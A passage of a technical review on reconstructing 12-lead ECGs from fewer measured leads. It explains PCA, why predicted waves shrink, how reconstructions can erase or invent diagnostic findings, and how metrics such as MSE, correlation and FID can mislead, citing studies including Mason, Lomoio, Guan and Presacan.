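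Population coefficients may also be wrong for a patient because of body shape, even if the heart is a perfect dipole. *Reconstruction of 12-lead ECG* cites a comparison in which patient-specific models did better with three input leads than population models did with four. Going from four leads to three reduced the average correlation from 0.994 to 0.983 for patient-specific models and from 0.963 to 0.926 for population models.

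The coefficients also vary within one patient, because the heart shifts when the patient changes position. Castells, Laguna and colleagues (2007) report in *Principal Component Analysis in ECG Signal Processing* that a change of position often alters the ST segment and T wave by more than 0.4 mV. That is 4 mm on paper, more than any STEMI threshold. Coefficients calibrated with the patient lying down may therefore be wrong once the patient sits up.

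### How many components an ECG needs

Principal component analysis (PCA) can measure how far real ECGs depart from a dipole. It replaces the eight independent leads with eight new traces, called components, each a weighted sum of the originals. The first component captures as much of the signal as one trace can, the next captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. For a perfect dipole, the first three components would capture the whole signal.

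Hnatkova, Andršová and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial distribution of physiologic 12-lead QRS complex*, used a closely related decomposition on 382,019 short recordings from 639 healthy adults. The first three components accounted for about 97% of the area of the QRS complex, but this varied between individuals and was only 88% in one 37-year-old man. Components four to six added 2.4% in women and 2.9% in men, and the last two were mostly noise.

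The third component contributed just 3% to 4%, because in a normal heart the vector stays close to a single plane during the QRS complex. If the orientation of that plane differs from person to person, this would help explain why patient-specific models can work with fewer leads.

The evidence is thinner for diseased hearts. Presacan and colleagues report that the first three components explain 98% of the variance in healthy people and less in acute and chronic heart disease, but they give no figure for patients. Gradowski and Buchner found larger reconstruction errors in diseased ECGs than in healthy ones, but did not break the errors down by disease. Zhang and colleagues analysed 3,000 recordings from PTB-XL, where more than half of the ECGs are abnormal, and needed four components to explain 90% of the variance and ten to explain 99%. Disease, the method, or both may account for some of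 the difference from the figures for healthy people.

Pooling data from many people is one reason published figures differ. If each person's heart vector varies mainly along its own directions, components fitted to everyone must cover more variation. Castells and colleagues show a similar effect when compressing a single lead. They rebuilt one ECG from two waveforms fitted to that patient, but used eight when the waveforms came from thousands of people. The figure of 99.12% for three leads in *Reconstruction of 12-lead ECG* also comes from patient-specific coefficients.

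The share of the ECG that three components capture also depends on how it is measured. Hnatkova and colleagues measured area, whereas most other studies measure variance or energy, which depend on squared voltage. If the part that three components miss is a tenth as tall as the original trace throughout, it makes up 10% of the area but only 1% of the energy. This may be why *A novel noninvasive surface ECG analysis using interlead QRS dispersion* reports that the first three components contain 99% of ECG energy.

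Studies also differ in which waves they analyse. *Identification of Patients with Potential Atrial Fibrillation during Sinus Rhythm* found that three components explained 99% of the variance, but this figure applies only to the P wave.

Only eight of the twelve leads are independent, so at most eight components can differ from zero. Zhang and colleagues' ten components must therefore include something other than the heart's signal. Rescaling each lead separately in each recording would break the limb-lead identities and could produce extra components.

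These percentages don't show that three measured leads are enough, because each principal component is a mixture of all eight independent leads and calculating it requires a full recording. A device that records three leads measures the signal along three particular directions, which may be far from the best three.

Even a small share of unexplained variance can matter clinically. In Presacan and colleagues' normal ECGs, the SD of V3 was 0.231 mV. If three components leave 2% of that lead's variance unexplained, the typical error is 0.033 mV, enough to lower a 2.2 mm ST elevation to below the 2 mm threshold. Much of the error probably falls within the QRS complex, where voltages are largest, so the effect on the ST segment may be smaller.

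A reconstruction based purely on a dipole would discard the remainder, which predicts survival even though doctors cannot see it on a printout. *QRS micro-fragmentation as a mortality predictor* (2022), by Hnatkova's group, projected each QRS complex onto the three dimensions that fit it best, rebuilt the leads and measured the difference from the originals. It covered 7,779 people in three populations: patients with implanted defibrillators, patients with severe heart abnormalities and the general public. A larger difference predicted a higher risk of death in all three.

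### Why predicted waves shrink

Suppose a model has to predict the height of one wave in a missing lead. Call the true height y, the measured leads x and the prediction f(x). For patients who share the same measured leads, the expected squared error is:

E[(y − f)² | x] = Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − f)²

Here E means the average, Var means the variance, and "| x" restricts both to patients with those measured leads. The model cannot change Var(y | x), the real variation among these patients. The other term is zero when f equals E[y | x], so squared error is lowest on average when the model predicts the average height among patients with the same measured leads. This average is the conditional mean, written ŷ below.

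The total variance of y splits in the same way:

Var(y) = Var(ŷ) + E[Var(y | x)]

R² is the share of the variance in the true wave heights y that the predicted heights ŷ explain, so Var(ŷ) = R² · Var(y). Unless the measured leads determine the wave completely, R² is below 1 and the predicted heights vary less than the true ones. This shrinkage follows from minimising squared error, so a larger network or more training data reduces it only by raising R², and the measured leads limit how high R² can go.

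To see what happens to an individual wave, note that the error y − ŷ is uncorrelated with ŷ. The covariance of ŷ and y is therefore Var(ŷ), and the line that best predicts ŷ from y has a slope of Var(ŷ)/Var(y), or R². If the relation is linear and μ is the population average:

average prediction for a true height y = μ + R²(y − μ)

Suppose a wave's height has a mean of 1.0 mV and an SD of 0.4 mV, and the R² of its prediction is 0.25. A true height of 1.8 mV, two SDs above the mean, then gives an average prediction of 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.2 mV, and a true height of 0.4 mV gives 0.85 mV. The predictions have an SD of only 0.2 mV, and the expected squared error is 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.12 mV².

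The predictions are still unbiased in the sense that, among all patients with a prediction of 1.2 mV, the true heights average 1.2 mV. But the true heights have an SD of 0.35 mV, so if they follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie between about 0.5 and 1.9 mV. A printed trace shows the 1.2 mV without this range.

In practice, R² depends heavily on the inputs and on what the model predicts. *AI-enhanced reconstruction of the 12-lead electrocardiogram* reports an R² of 0.54 for chest leads predicted from two limb leads, and 0.73 when V3 is added as an input. If a model with these R² values predicted the conditional mean, the SD of its output would be 73% and 85% of the true SD, respectively. But these R² values are for whole traces, where much of the variation is the rise and fall common to every heartbeat. Differences in wave height between patients are harder to predict.

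The theory also predicts that the true height explains a share of 1 − R² of the variation in the errors. Presacan and colleagues found an R² of 0.05 for R waves in V3 predicted from lead I, which implies a share of 0.95, and they measured 0.92.

### Realistic traces have larger errors

A model can avoid the reduced spread by drawing a random height from the distribution among patients with the same measured leads, instead of predicting the average height. Multi-step diffusion models are designed to do this. The drawn heights then vary as much as real ones, with an SD of 0.4 mV in the example.

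Using a drawn height instead of the conditional mean increases the error. In the example, the true height and the drawn height each vary independently around the conditional mean with a variance of 0.12 mV². These variances add, so the expected squared error doubles to 0.24 mV². Averaging k draws for the same patient reduces it to 0.12 × (1 + 1/k) mV², but the average of many draws approaches the conditional mean, so the shrinkage returns.

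Stretching the conditional mean is a simpler way to restore the spread. Doubling each prediction's distance from 1.0 mV also gives an SD of 0.4 mV. The table compares the three methods, assuming normal distributions. Out of 10,000 patients, 228 actually have a wave above 1.8 mV.

| | Conditional mean | Stretched mean | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD of predicted heights | 0.2 mV | 0.4 mV | 0.4 mV |
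| Expected squared error | 0.12 mV² | 0.16 mV² | 0.24 mV² |
| Average prediction for a true 1.8 mV wave | 1.2 mV | 1.4 mV | 1.2 mV |
| Patients with a prediction above 1.8 mV | Fewer than 1 | 228 | 228 |
| Patients correctly predicted above 1.8 mV | Fewer than 1 | 41 | 17 |

The random draws produce the right number of tall waves, but mostly in the wrong patients. For someone whose wave is 1.8 mV tall, the draws are also no closer to that height on average than the conditional mean is. The stretched mean does better on both counts, but it gives the same height to everyone with the same measured leads. Its predicted lead looks realistic by itself but follows the measured leads too closely.

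Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli proved a general version of this conflict in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2018), a paper on restoring damaged images. They defined realism as the similarity between the distribution of the outputs and the distribution of real images. Among the best possible methods, those with lower average error produce less realistic outputs, and those with more realistic outputs have higher average error. Perfect realism is possible with an average squared error no more than twice the minimum, and the stretched mean is an example with an error below that limit.

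The trade-off explains why a reconstruction's convincing look is poor evidence that it is accurate. It is also consistent with Lomoio and colleagues' finding that correlations were lower when their diffusion model used six steps instead of one.

### Invented and erased findings

The true height of a wave is the sum of two parts:

y = E[y | x] + r

The measured leads determine E[y | x] but not r. A poorly trained model can get either part wrong, but better training corrects only errors in E[y | x]. Invented and erased findings, in the strict sense, are errors in r that change a diagnosis. A finding is erased if the diagnostic feature appears only in the recorded ECG, and invented if it appears only in the reconstruction.

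A conditional mean sets r to zero, so it tends to erase real features. In the example, it misses nearly all of the 228 tall waves and adds almost no false ones. A random draw replaces r with a value from another plausible patient, so it misses 211 of the tall waves and adds 211 false ones.

Shrinkage towards the average can erase a finding by making a wave larger. After an old heart attack at the front of the heart, the R waves in the chest leads can be abnormally low. Shrinkage raises them, so the trace looks healthier than it should.

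Averaging can also create a false finding. Suppose that, among patients with the same signals in the measured leads, half have an upright T wave of 0.3 mV in V2 and half have an inverted one of −0.3 mV. The conditional mean is a flat T wave, which none of them has. Castells and colleagues note that a flattened T wave can itself be a sign of poor blood supply.

The average also depends on who was in the training data. Presacan and colleagues trained on normal ECGs, where the ST segment in V2 averaged 0.09 mV. Suppose heart attack patients average 0.30 mV and the measured leads give no clue to which group a patient belongs. If 10% of the training patients had heart attacks, the best prediction for everyone is 0.11 mV. If half did, it is 0.20 mV. Presacan and colleagues warn that their network would give a normal ST segment to a patient whose heart attack is invisible in the input lead. They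 also speculate that a network trained only on ECGs from heart attack patients would show signs of a heart attack in healthy people.

### No new information about the patient

Information theory gives a limit that applies to every design. Let D be the patient's diagnosis, X the measured leads and Ŷ the reconstruction. The mutual information I(D; X) measures how much X reduces the uncertainty about D. The model calculates Ŷ from X, sometimes with random numbers that have nothing to do with the patient. Once X is known, Ŷ therefore gives no further information about D, and I(D; X, Ŷ) = I(D; X). Since Ŷ alone cannot be more informative than X and Ŷ together:

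I(D; Ŷ) ≤ I(D; X)

A reconstruction can't contain more information about the patient's heart than the measured leads it was computed from, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If a model uses only lead I, two patients with identical recordings get the same reconstruction, or random draws from the same distribution, even if only one of them is having a heart attack. So even the best possible reader can't diagnose more accurately from the reconstructed ECG than from the measured leads.

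A reconstruction can still help because real readers are not ideal ones. Cardiologists and most ECG software are trained to interpret 12 leads in a standard layout, and they may miss a pattern in one lead that they would recognise in that layout. The model also applies knowledge of typical hearts from its training data. A patient's sex, age and build affect wave heights in the other leads, and Presacan and colleagues suggest that networks infer these traits from lead I. They offer this as the likely reason their GAN outperformed linear regression. In that case, the network made information already in lead I easier to use.

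The familiar format can also make a finding look better supported than it is. STEMI criteria require ST elevation in two neighbouring leads, partly so that a second electrode confirms the finding. If a model predicts both V2 and V3 from lead I, elevation in both is not independent confirmation, because both predictions come from the same measurement.

Only further data about the patient can raise the limit, such as age and sex, the signal from another electrode, or an earlier 12-lead ECG. Patient-specific coefficients are calculated from an earlier ECG.

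## Comparing reconstructed and recorded waveforms

The most direct test of a reconstruction is to subtract it from the recorded ECG and average the differences. Almost every study reports this average, which works reasonably well for ranking models on the same data. However, it is a poor measure of whether a reconstruction preserves diagnostic findings. A finding such as ST elevation takes up only a small part of each heartbeat, so failing to reproduce it barely changes the average.

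### Squared error, absolute error, correlation and R²

Let y_t be the recorded voltage of one lead at sample t, ŷ_t the predicted voltage and T the number of samples. Write ȳ for the average of the recorded trace and m for the average of the predicted one. The usual scores are:

- Mean squared error: MSE = (1/T) Σ (y_t − ŷ_t)²
- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/T) Σ |y_t − ŷ_t|
- Correlation: PCC = Σ (y_t − ȳ)(ŷ_t − m) / √[Σ (y_t − ȳ)² · Σ (ŷ_t − m)²]
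- R² = 1 − Σ (y_t − ŷ_t)² / Σ (y_t − ȳ)²

MSE is in mV², and its square root (RMSE) is in mV, like MAE. An error of 0.4 mV adds as much to the MSE as 16 errors of 0.1 mV, but only as much to the MAE as four such errors. If errors follow a normal distribution, the RMSE is 1.25 times the MAE. A higher ratio means short bursts of large error dominate.

An error contributes its square, multiplied by the share of time it lasts, to the MSE. Suppose a heartbeat lasts 800 ms and the reconstruction is perfect, except that the ST segment is 0.1 mV too low for 100 ms. In most leads, this error is enough to hide a STEMI. It adds 0.1² × 100/800 = 0.00125 mV² to the MSE, about a tenth of the average error that Federico Mason and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI-enhanced reconstruction of the 12-lead electrocardiogram*. If only two of five predicted leads have the error, the MSE averaged over the five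 leads rises by 0.0005 mV². An R wave that is 0.3 mV too low for 20 ms adds 0.00225 mV², nearly twice as much as the ST error, though it would rarely matter in an emergency.

R² compares the squared error with the lead's variance. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and negative for one with more squared error than a flat line at the lead's average. Correlation depends only on whether the two traces rise and fall together. The table shows the effects of three errors, each applied separately to an otherwise perfect reconstruction of a lead with an SD of 0.231 mV, the value for V3 in the normal ECGs of Presacan and colleagues.

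| Error | MSE | R² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST segment off by 0.1 mV for 100 ms of each beat | 0.00125 mV² | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Whole trace 0.1 mV too high | 0.0100 mV² | 0.81 | 1 |
| Every wave at half its height | 0.0133 mV² | 0.75 | 1 |

The ST error could cause a patient to miss emergency treatment, yet it has the best MSE and R² of the three. Raising the whole trace does no harm, since doctors measure the ST segment from the trace's own baseline, but it lowers R² to 0.81. Halving every wave would erase most signs of hypertrophy but leave the correlation at 1.

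### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two collections of ECGs instead of two traces. A pretrained network turns each ECG into a list of features. The score compares the averages μ and covariance matrices Σ of those features in the real ECGs (r) and the generated ones (g):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the SD. If the feature is wave height, as in the earlier example, real heights have an SD of 0.4 mV. Predictions of the conditional mean have an SD of 0.2 mV, so their distance from the real heights is 0.04 mV². Random draws have a distance of zero, although their squared error is twice as large.

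The FID measures realism across a group and does not match each reconstruction to its own patient. Shuffling the reconstructions so that every patient received another patient's ECG would leave the FID unchanged. It therefore cannot detect an invented or erased finding in one person.

*ImputeECG* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports FID alongside pointwise errors. Its model fills gaps in time, for example when a printout shows only 2.5 of the 10 seconds in each lead, and the scores cover only the missing stretches. On the Chinese collection CPSC2018, the model and an adversarial network called Pix2Pix had almost the same FID (0.0012 and 0.0014), but Pix2Pix's mean absolute error was more than twice as large (0.113 against 0.049).

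FID values from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same feature network. WearECG, the model by Guan and colleagues, has an FID of 11.34, thousands of times higher than the figures above, but its traces are not necessarily less realistic.

### Mason and colleagues: 627,842 ECGs

Mason and colleagues used ECGs that Scripps Health, a Californian hospital system, recorded between 2008 and 2019. They took all 313,921 ECGs whose reports mentioned a heart attack, old or new, and added an equal number chosen at random from the rest. The 627,842 ECGs came from 277,174 people. The test set held 95,015 of the ECGs, and no patient appeared in both training and test data.

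Their convolutional network predicts only the chest leads and calculates the limb leads exactly from I and II. Its output is in millivolts, so the errors can be converted to millimetres on ECG paper. The predicted chest leads had an average R² of 53.7% and an MSE of 0.0247 mV² when the network used only I and II. Adding V3 as a third input raised R² to 73.0% and lowered the MSE to 0.0127 mV², which is a root mean square error of 0.113 mV, or about 1.1 mm.

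The network outputs all six chest leads even when V3 is one of its inputs. If the average includes V3 with an error close to zero, the mean squared error over the other five leads is about 0.0152 mV², which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 1.2 mm on a standard ECG trace. Part of the improvement would then come from counting a lead that the device already records.

| ECGs | R², I and II | R², I, II and V3 | MSE, I and II | MSE, I, II and V3 |
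|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.7% | 73.0% | 0.0247 mV² | 0.0127 mV² |
| Normal sinus rhythm | 55.6% | 74.4% | 0.0205 mV² | 0.0105 mV² |
| Ischaemia | 46.0% | 69.2% | 0.0339 mV² | 0.0172 mV² |
| Women | 53.2% | 72.5% | 0.0199 mV² | 0.0114 mV² |
| Men | 53.5% | 73.4% | 0.0290 mV² | 0.0138 mV² |

The ST segment matters most in ischaemia, when part of the heart muscle receives too little blood. Even when V3 was measured, the squared error was 64% higher in ECGs labelled with ischaemia than in ECGs with a normal rhythm. The root mean square error was 0.131 mV (1.3 mm), which exceeds the 1 mm of ST elevation that defines a STEMI in most leads.

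That comparison is only a warning, because the score covers the whole heartbeat and does not show how much of the error is in the ST segment. Much of it could be in the QRS complex, although Gradowski and Buchner identified the T wave as the main source of error in their own reconstructions.

It helps to report both MSE and R², as the results for men and women show. When the chest leads were reconstructed from leads I and II, the MSE was 46% higher in men, but R² was almost identical. This is probably because men's chest leads have taller waves, so the same proportional error is larger in millivolts.

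### BiMa-ECGSR: six lead sets and three countries

Lomoio and colleagues trained a separate version of BiMa-ECGSR for each of six lead sets, all on German recordings from PTB-XL. They tested the models on 2,198 held-out PTB-XL recordings, 10,275 from Georgia in the United States and 43,559 from China. They did not use the American or Chinese recordings to train the models or choose their final versions. For comparison, they fitted the linear filter described earlier to the same inputs.

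The table gives the median correlation over the predicted chest leads, with the network first and the linear filter second.

| Measured leads | PTB-XL | Georgia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.919 / 0.783 | 0.849 / 0.741 | 0.876 / 0.752 |
| II | 0.917 / 0.785 | 0.867 / 0.763 | 0.874 / 0.765 |
| I, II | 0.939 / 0.849 | 0.886 / 0.815 | 0.903 / 0.810 |
| I, II, V1 | 0.964 / 0.930 | 0.924 / 0.900 | 0.943 / 0.904 |
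| I, II, V2 | 0.971 / 0.950 | 0.939 / 0.927 | 0.949 / 0.926 |
| I, II, V1, V4 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.962 / 0.947 | 0.965 / 0.947 |

The network did better than the linear filter in all 18 comparisons, but its margin on PTB-XL shrank from 0.136 with lead I to 0.016 with four leads. With four leads, the filter had the higher correlation in about 23% of PTB-XL recordings, and Lomoio and colleagues consider a well-fitted filter a strong alternative that needs very little computation. On an ordinary processor, the filter took about 1 millisecond per ten-second recording, while the lead II network took 1.3 seconds.

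The network improved on the filter most in leads that point in a very different direction from the input lead. With lead I as input, the correlation in aVF was 0.713 for the network and 0.390 for the filter, and in V2 it was 0.892 and 0.557. The improvement was also large for abnormal conduction, where chest leads predicted from lead II had a correlation of 0.880 with the network and 0.670 with the filter.

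Both methods were less accurate on data from outside PTB-XL, and the network usually lost more accuracy than the filter when there were few input leads. With only lead I as input, the network's correlation dropped by 0.070 in Georgia, compared with 0.043 for the filter. With four measured leads, the drops were nearly equal (0.017 for the network and 0.016 for the filter). Part of the network's single-lead advantage therefore seems to depend on patterns that hold less well in other populations or on other machines.

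The three versions for lead II ranked in the same order in Georgia and China as on PTB-XL, where regression scored 0.914, one-step diffusion 0.903 and six-step diffusion 0.862. The difference between regression and one-step diffusion was less consistent in individual recordings, with regression scoring higher in only 63% of those in PTB-XL.

One-step diffusion had a lower absolute error than six-step diffusion in 99.8% of recordings. Theory predicts this ranking for pointwise scores, but the ranking does not show which model removes fewer real findings or adds fewer false ones.

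Lomoio and colleagues picked their example traces by a fixed rule instead of by eye. They describe their main examples, which are at the 90th percentile of correlation, as good but typical. "Typical" is generous, since only a tenth of the reconstructions in each group were better. In the examples reconstructed from leads I, II and V1, the correlations were 0.968 for the ECG labelled with a heart attack, 0.950 for left bundle branch block and 0.972 for hypertrophy, and the predicted chest leads closely followed the recorded ones.

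The poor examples, from the 10th percentile, scored between 0.620 and 0.768 and lacked features of individual chest leads. In a recording labelled with left ventricular hypertrophy, the reconstructed V3 had a correlation of 0.244 with the recorded lead, lower than even the linear filter's 0.450. In one recording from Georgia, the correlation for V3 was −0.362, so the predicted trace tended to fall where the recorded one rose. Some of these recordings had noisy or unusual leads that neither method could reproduce. But a tenth of reconstructions scored lower than these examples, and a doctor with only the reduced lead set could not tell which ones they were.

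### WearECG: errors for each lead

Guan and colleagues report WearECG's errors separately for each lead. The table shows the MSE in thousandths, so 1.00 means 0.00100.

| Lead | Predicted from II, V1 and V5 | Predicted from I alone |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.75 | measured |
| II | measured | 0.76 |
| III | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| aVR | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| aVL | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| aVF | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| V1 | measured | 1.47 |
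| V2 | 1.26 | 1.43 |
| V3 | 1.35 | 1.58 |
| V4 | 1.38 | 1.72 |
| V5 | measured | 1.59 |
| V6 | 1.40 | 1.72 |
| Average | 1.00 | 1.31 |

The two chest leads in the main set reduce the errors surprisingly little. Although V2 lies next to V1, measuring V1 and V5 lowers V2's error by only 12% compared with lead I alone. V6 lies next to V5 but still has the largest error in the main set. This may be because much of the error arises when the model compresses the ECG into a few numbers, whichever leads it receives. The model's errors on its own input leads would help test this explanation, but the table omits them.

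Guan and colleagues also tested reconstruction from I, II and V3, with an average error of 1.13. The table for that set is mislabeled, listing the inputs I and V3 as predicted leads and leaving out V1 and V5. Its nine labels are the same as for the main set, so they were most likely copied from there. If the nine numbers follow the usual lead order, the surprisingly large error of 1.62 under "aVF" belongs to V1.

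Under that reading, the errors for III, aVR, aVL and aVF are 0.85, 0.61, 0.67 and 0.70. All four should be zero, because I and II determine these leads exactly. Setting them to zero lowers the average for I, II and V3 from 1.13 to 0.82. That is below the main set's 1.00, and I, II and V3 need only one chest electrode, while the main set needs two. A device that records standard V1 and V5 could also calculate its limb leads, which would lower the main set's average to 0.60. The published averages therefore do not show which set a device should record.

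The text and the table also disagree on the main results:

- **FID for the main set:** 12.64 in the text and 11.34 in the table. If the text is right, the main set did worse than lead I alone, which has an FID of 12.52.
- **Average MSE from lead I alone:** 0.00112 in the text and 0.00131 in the table. The rows of the table average 0.00131.
- **Names of the scores:** the text gives an MAE of 0.00100 and an MSE of 0.01782 for the main set, and the table has them the other way round. The table must be right, since the text's version would require at least one error of 17.8 units, far beyond any ECG voltage in millivolts.

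Guan and colleagues give no voltage unit for any of these errors and describe rescaling each lead as optional, so comparing their model with that of Mason and colleagues requires knowing the unit. If it is the millivolt, the root mean square error is 0.032 mV, or 0.3 mm. With I, II and V3 as inputs, the chest-lead MSE would be about a ninth of what Mason and colleagues found with the same inputs. If one unit is instead 5 mV, as in the scaling Mason and colleagues apply to their inputs, an MSE of 0.00100 would equal 0.025 mV², twice the error of their model.

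Fang and colleagues trained their model on PTB-XL. When given 2.5 seconds of each lead, it had a mean absolute error of 0.190 on PTB-XL and 0.049 on the external recordings. Models seldom do four times better on unfamiliar data, so the two datasets probably had different voltage scales.

### Why the scores can look too good

When a device measures leads I and II, the other four limb leads can be calculated exactly, but many averages of reconstruction accuracy include them. BiMa-ECGSR, using I and II on PTB-XL, had a median correlation of 0.980 over all predicted leads and 0.939 over the chest leads. The linear filter combined with exact limb leads had median correlations of 0.959 and 0.849, respectively.

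The effect is even stronger with I, II, V1 and V4. Half of the eight missing leads can then be calculated exactly from I and II, so the median over all eight falls between the exact leads and the best chest-lead predictions. The linear method scored higher than the network (0.999 versus 0.995) because the network only approximates the limb-lead identities. On the chest leads alone, the network scored higher (0.979 versus 0.962).

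**Rescaling each lead.** Lomoio and colleagues' rescaling, described earlier, removes differences in wave height between patients, so their scores do not measure errors in height. Their mean absolute error for chest leads predicted from four leads was 0.174 SD, which equals 0.04 mV in a lead with an SD of 0.231 mV and 0.10 mV in one with an SD of 0.6 mV. They acknowledge that they did not assess absolute voltages or criteria that depend on them.

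A high correlation doesn't show that the amplitude is right, even when the traces haven't been rescaled. BiMa-ECGSR reconstructed V3 from lead I with a median correlation of 0.866. Presacan and colleagues also used lead I and PTB-XL, but their predictions explained only 5% of the variation in V3's R-wave height. The models and patients differ, but the two results are compatible, because a predicted trace can rise and fall at the right moments in every patient and still have roughly the same height in all of them.

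If a study reports only the median, readers cannot tell how bad the worse half of its results are. In Mason and colleagues' data, 2.9% of the ECGs showed signs of an acute heart attack. A model could fail on every one of them and the median would hardly change. Lomoio and colleagues also pool all leads before taking the median. With 11 predicted leads, V3 could be wrong in every patient and still account for only 9% of the values.

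For lead II on PTB-XL, the 95% confidence interval around the median of 0.914 runs from 0.911 to 0.916. This narrow interval shows how precisely the study estimated the median, not how much accuracy varies between patients. Gradowski and Buchner report both the mean and the median squared error because a few extreme recordings raise the mean. They attribute many of these recordings to rare diseases or sharp artefacts, and patients with rare diseases are among those for whom a reconstruction most needs testing.

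These choices help explain why two results for chest leads predicted from I and II seem to conflict. Mason and colleagues report an R² of 0.54, while Lomoio and colleagues report a correlation of 0.939, which is 0.88 when squared. The R² is an average that includes voltage errors, from a dataset in which half the ECG records mention a heart attack, whereas the correlation is a median that excludes errors in scale, from a dataset with fewer heart attacks. The gap therefore doesn't show that the newer network is better.

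### Which leads to measure

The three leads that give the lowest waveform error are usually two limb leads and V3. Mason and colleagues got their lowest error by adding V3 to leads I and II, and slightly higher errors by adding V2 or V4 instead. V6 was the worst addition and improved only its neighbour, V5. Their result for V3 agrees with Gradowski and Buchner's.

In *Lead Selection Protocols for the Reconstruction of 12-Lead Electrocardiogram*, Obianom, Abdullahi and colleagues compared six published rules for choosing leads. They applied the same linear regression to each choice, using 1,000 normal ECGs from the CODE-15% collection. Three rules gave leads III, aVR and V3, which contain the same information as I, II and V3 because any two limb leads determine the others. Reconstructions from this set had an average correlation of 0.93 with the recorded waveforms and an RMSE of 0.10 mV. The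 other three sets had correlations between 0.74 and 0.83.

Much of that advantage comes from algebra, because the average covers nine leads and four of them (I, II, aVL and aVF) can be calculated exactly from III and aVR. If those four have a correlation of 1 and no error, the five chest leads have an average correlation of about 0.87 and an average error of about 0.18 mV. Each of the other three sets contains only one limb lead, so the regression had to estimate the other five.

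Measuring V3 also improves the average by removing a difficult lead from the test. Studies score only the leads that a model has to predict, so the scored leads change with the inputs, which can make comparisons misleading. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the correlation for the best linear model was 0.912 with six input leads and 0.855 with eleven, although extra inputs should not make any particular lead harder to predict. With eleven inputs, the score depends on a single missing lead. Gradowski and Buchner found that measuring V3 also improved predictions for the other chest leads, so its removal from the test doesn't fully explain the higher average.

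When given two chest leads, Gradowski and Buchner's networks had the lowest error with V2 and V4, so the best choice no longer includes V3. The same pair did best in the comparison described earlier. V2 and V4 lie on either side of V3, so together they probably supply much of its signal as well as information from a wider area of the chest.

A second limb lead helps less than a chest lead. Adding lead II to lead I raised BiMa-ECGSR's chest-lead correlation on PTB-XL from 0.919 to 0.939, and then adding V2 raised it to 0.971. Presacan and colleagues found no significant improvement from adding lead II.

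The lead set with the best correlation is not necessarily the best for diagnosis. With four inputs and linear regression, Zhang and colleagues got their highest average correlation on the Chinese recordings, 0.889, from III, aVR, V2 and V4. The set II, V1, V2 and V5 reached 0.770, yet an automatic classifier did slightly better with it. The first set's average is raised by four limb leads that can be calculated exactly from III and aVR. If each of those counts as 1, the predicted chest leads average only 0.778.

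## Measuring amplitudes and intervals: shrunken waves and invented findings

Doctors read an ECG by measuring features such as the height of an R wave, the level of an ST segment or the length of a QT interval, and comparing each with a threshold. Researchers can test a reconstruction by taking the same measurements from the recorded and reconstructed ECGs, but most measure only the average error of the whole trace. In April 2025, Presacan and colleagues compared wave heights and intervals in normal ECGs and concluded that their reconstructions were unsuitable for clinical use.

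### Wave heights in 952 normal ECGs

The study used 9,514 ECGs labelled normal from PTB-XL, from people aged 2 to 95. The researchers trained their adversarial network on 7,611 of these, used 951 to choose the final model and tested it on the remaining 952. One version of the network used only lead I as input, and the other used leads I and II. GE Healthcare's 12SL, a commercial program that measures ECGs automatically, measured both the recorded and the reconstructed leads.

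The table gives the mean and SD of some of these measurements in microvolts (µV). 100 µV is 0.1 mV, or 1 mm on paper. R² is the squared correlation between recorded and predicted values.

| Measurement | Recorded | Predicted from I | R² | Predicted from I and II | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R wave, V2 | 504 ± 306 | 329 ± 87 | 0.07 | 401 ± 111 | 0.10 |
| R wave, V3 | 856 ± 477 | 726 ± 132 | 0.05 | 784 ± 179 | 0.06 |
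| R wave, V6 | 1,073 ± 325 | 1,106 ± 192 | 0.09 | 1,038 ± 256 | 0.47 |
| S wave, V3 | 894 ± 427 | 703 ± 123 | 0.04 | 794 ± 182 | 0.09 |
| T wave, V3 | 481 ± 227 | 430 ± 123 | 0.20 | 514 ± 137 | 0.25 |
| ST segment, V2 | 91 ± 66 | 70 ± 34 | 0.36 | 85 ± 39 | 0.40 |
| ST segment, V3 | 73 ± 66 | 72 ± 36 | 0.49 | 75 ± 46 | 0.51 |

When lead I is the only input, the R waves predicted for V3 vary just over a quarter as much as the real ones and explain 5% of the real variation. Yet Presacan and colleagues write that nobody could have distinguished the traces from real ECGs by appearance alone. A doctor would therefore see a well-formed V3 with an R wave of about 0.7 mV in almost every patient.

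Presacan and colleagues also write that a second limb lead brought no significant benefit. Their figures support this for V2 and V3 but not for V6, where R² rose from 0.09 to 0.47 for the R wave and from 0.16 to 0.55 for the S wave. V6 is on the left side of the chest, and its direction is much closer than V3's to the plane of the limb leads.

### How to read a Bland-Altman plot

A Bland-Altman plot shows how many millimetres separate two measurements, which R² does not. Each patient is one point, with the average of the two measurements on the horizontal axis and their difference on the vertical axis. One horizontal line marks the mean difference, called the bias, and two more mark the limits of agreement, 1.96 SDs above and below it. The reader judges whether a difference as large as those limits would change a diagnosis. If the points slope, the difference depends on the size of the wave.

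When the R wave in V3 is predicted from lead I, it is on average 130 µV too small. The published SDs and R² imply that the differences have an SD of about 466 µV, so the 95% limits of agreement are roughly −1,040 and +780 µV. At the standard ECG scale of 10 mm/mV, the predicted wave can be 10 mm too short or nearly 8 mm too tall.

Presacan and colleagues plotted the error against the recorded height instead of against the average of the two heights. The points then slope steeply downwards, because the network makes small waves too tall and tall waves too small. The squared correlation between the error and the recorded height is 0.92. The researchers regard this as a sign of shrinkage, on the principle that errors should not depend on the height of the wave.

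### What the slope means

No imperfect model that minimises squared error can satisfy that principle. Let y be the recorded height, ŷ the best possible prediction and e = ŷ − y the error. As shown earlier, e is uncorrelated with ŷ. Since y = ŷ − e, the covariance of e and y is −Var(e), and Var(e) is (1 − R²) · Var(y). Therefore:

corr(e, y)² = Var(e)² / (Var(e) · Var(y)) = 1 − R²

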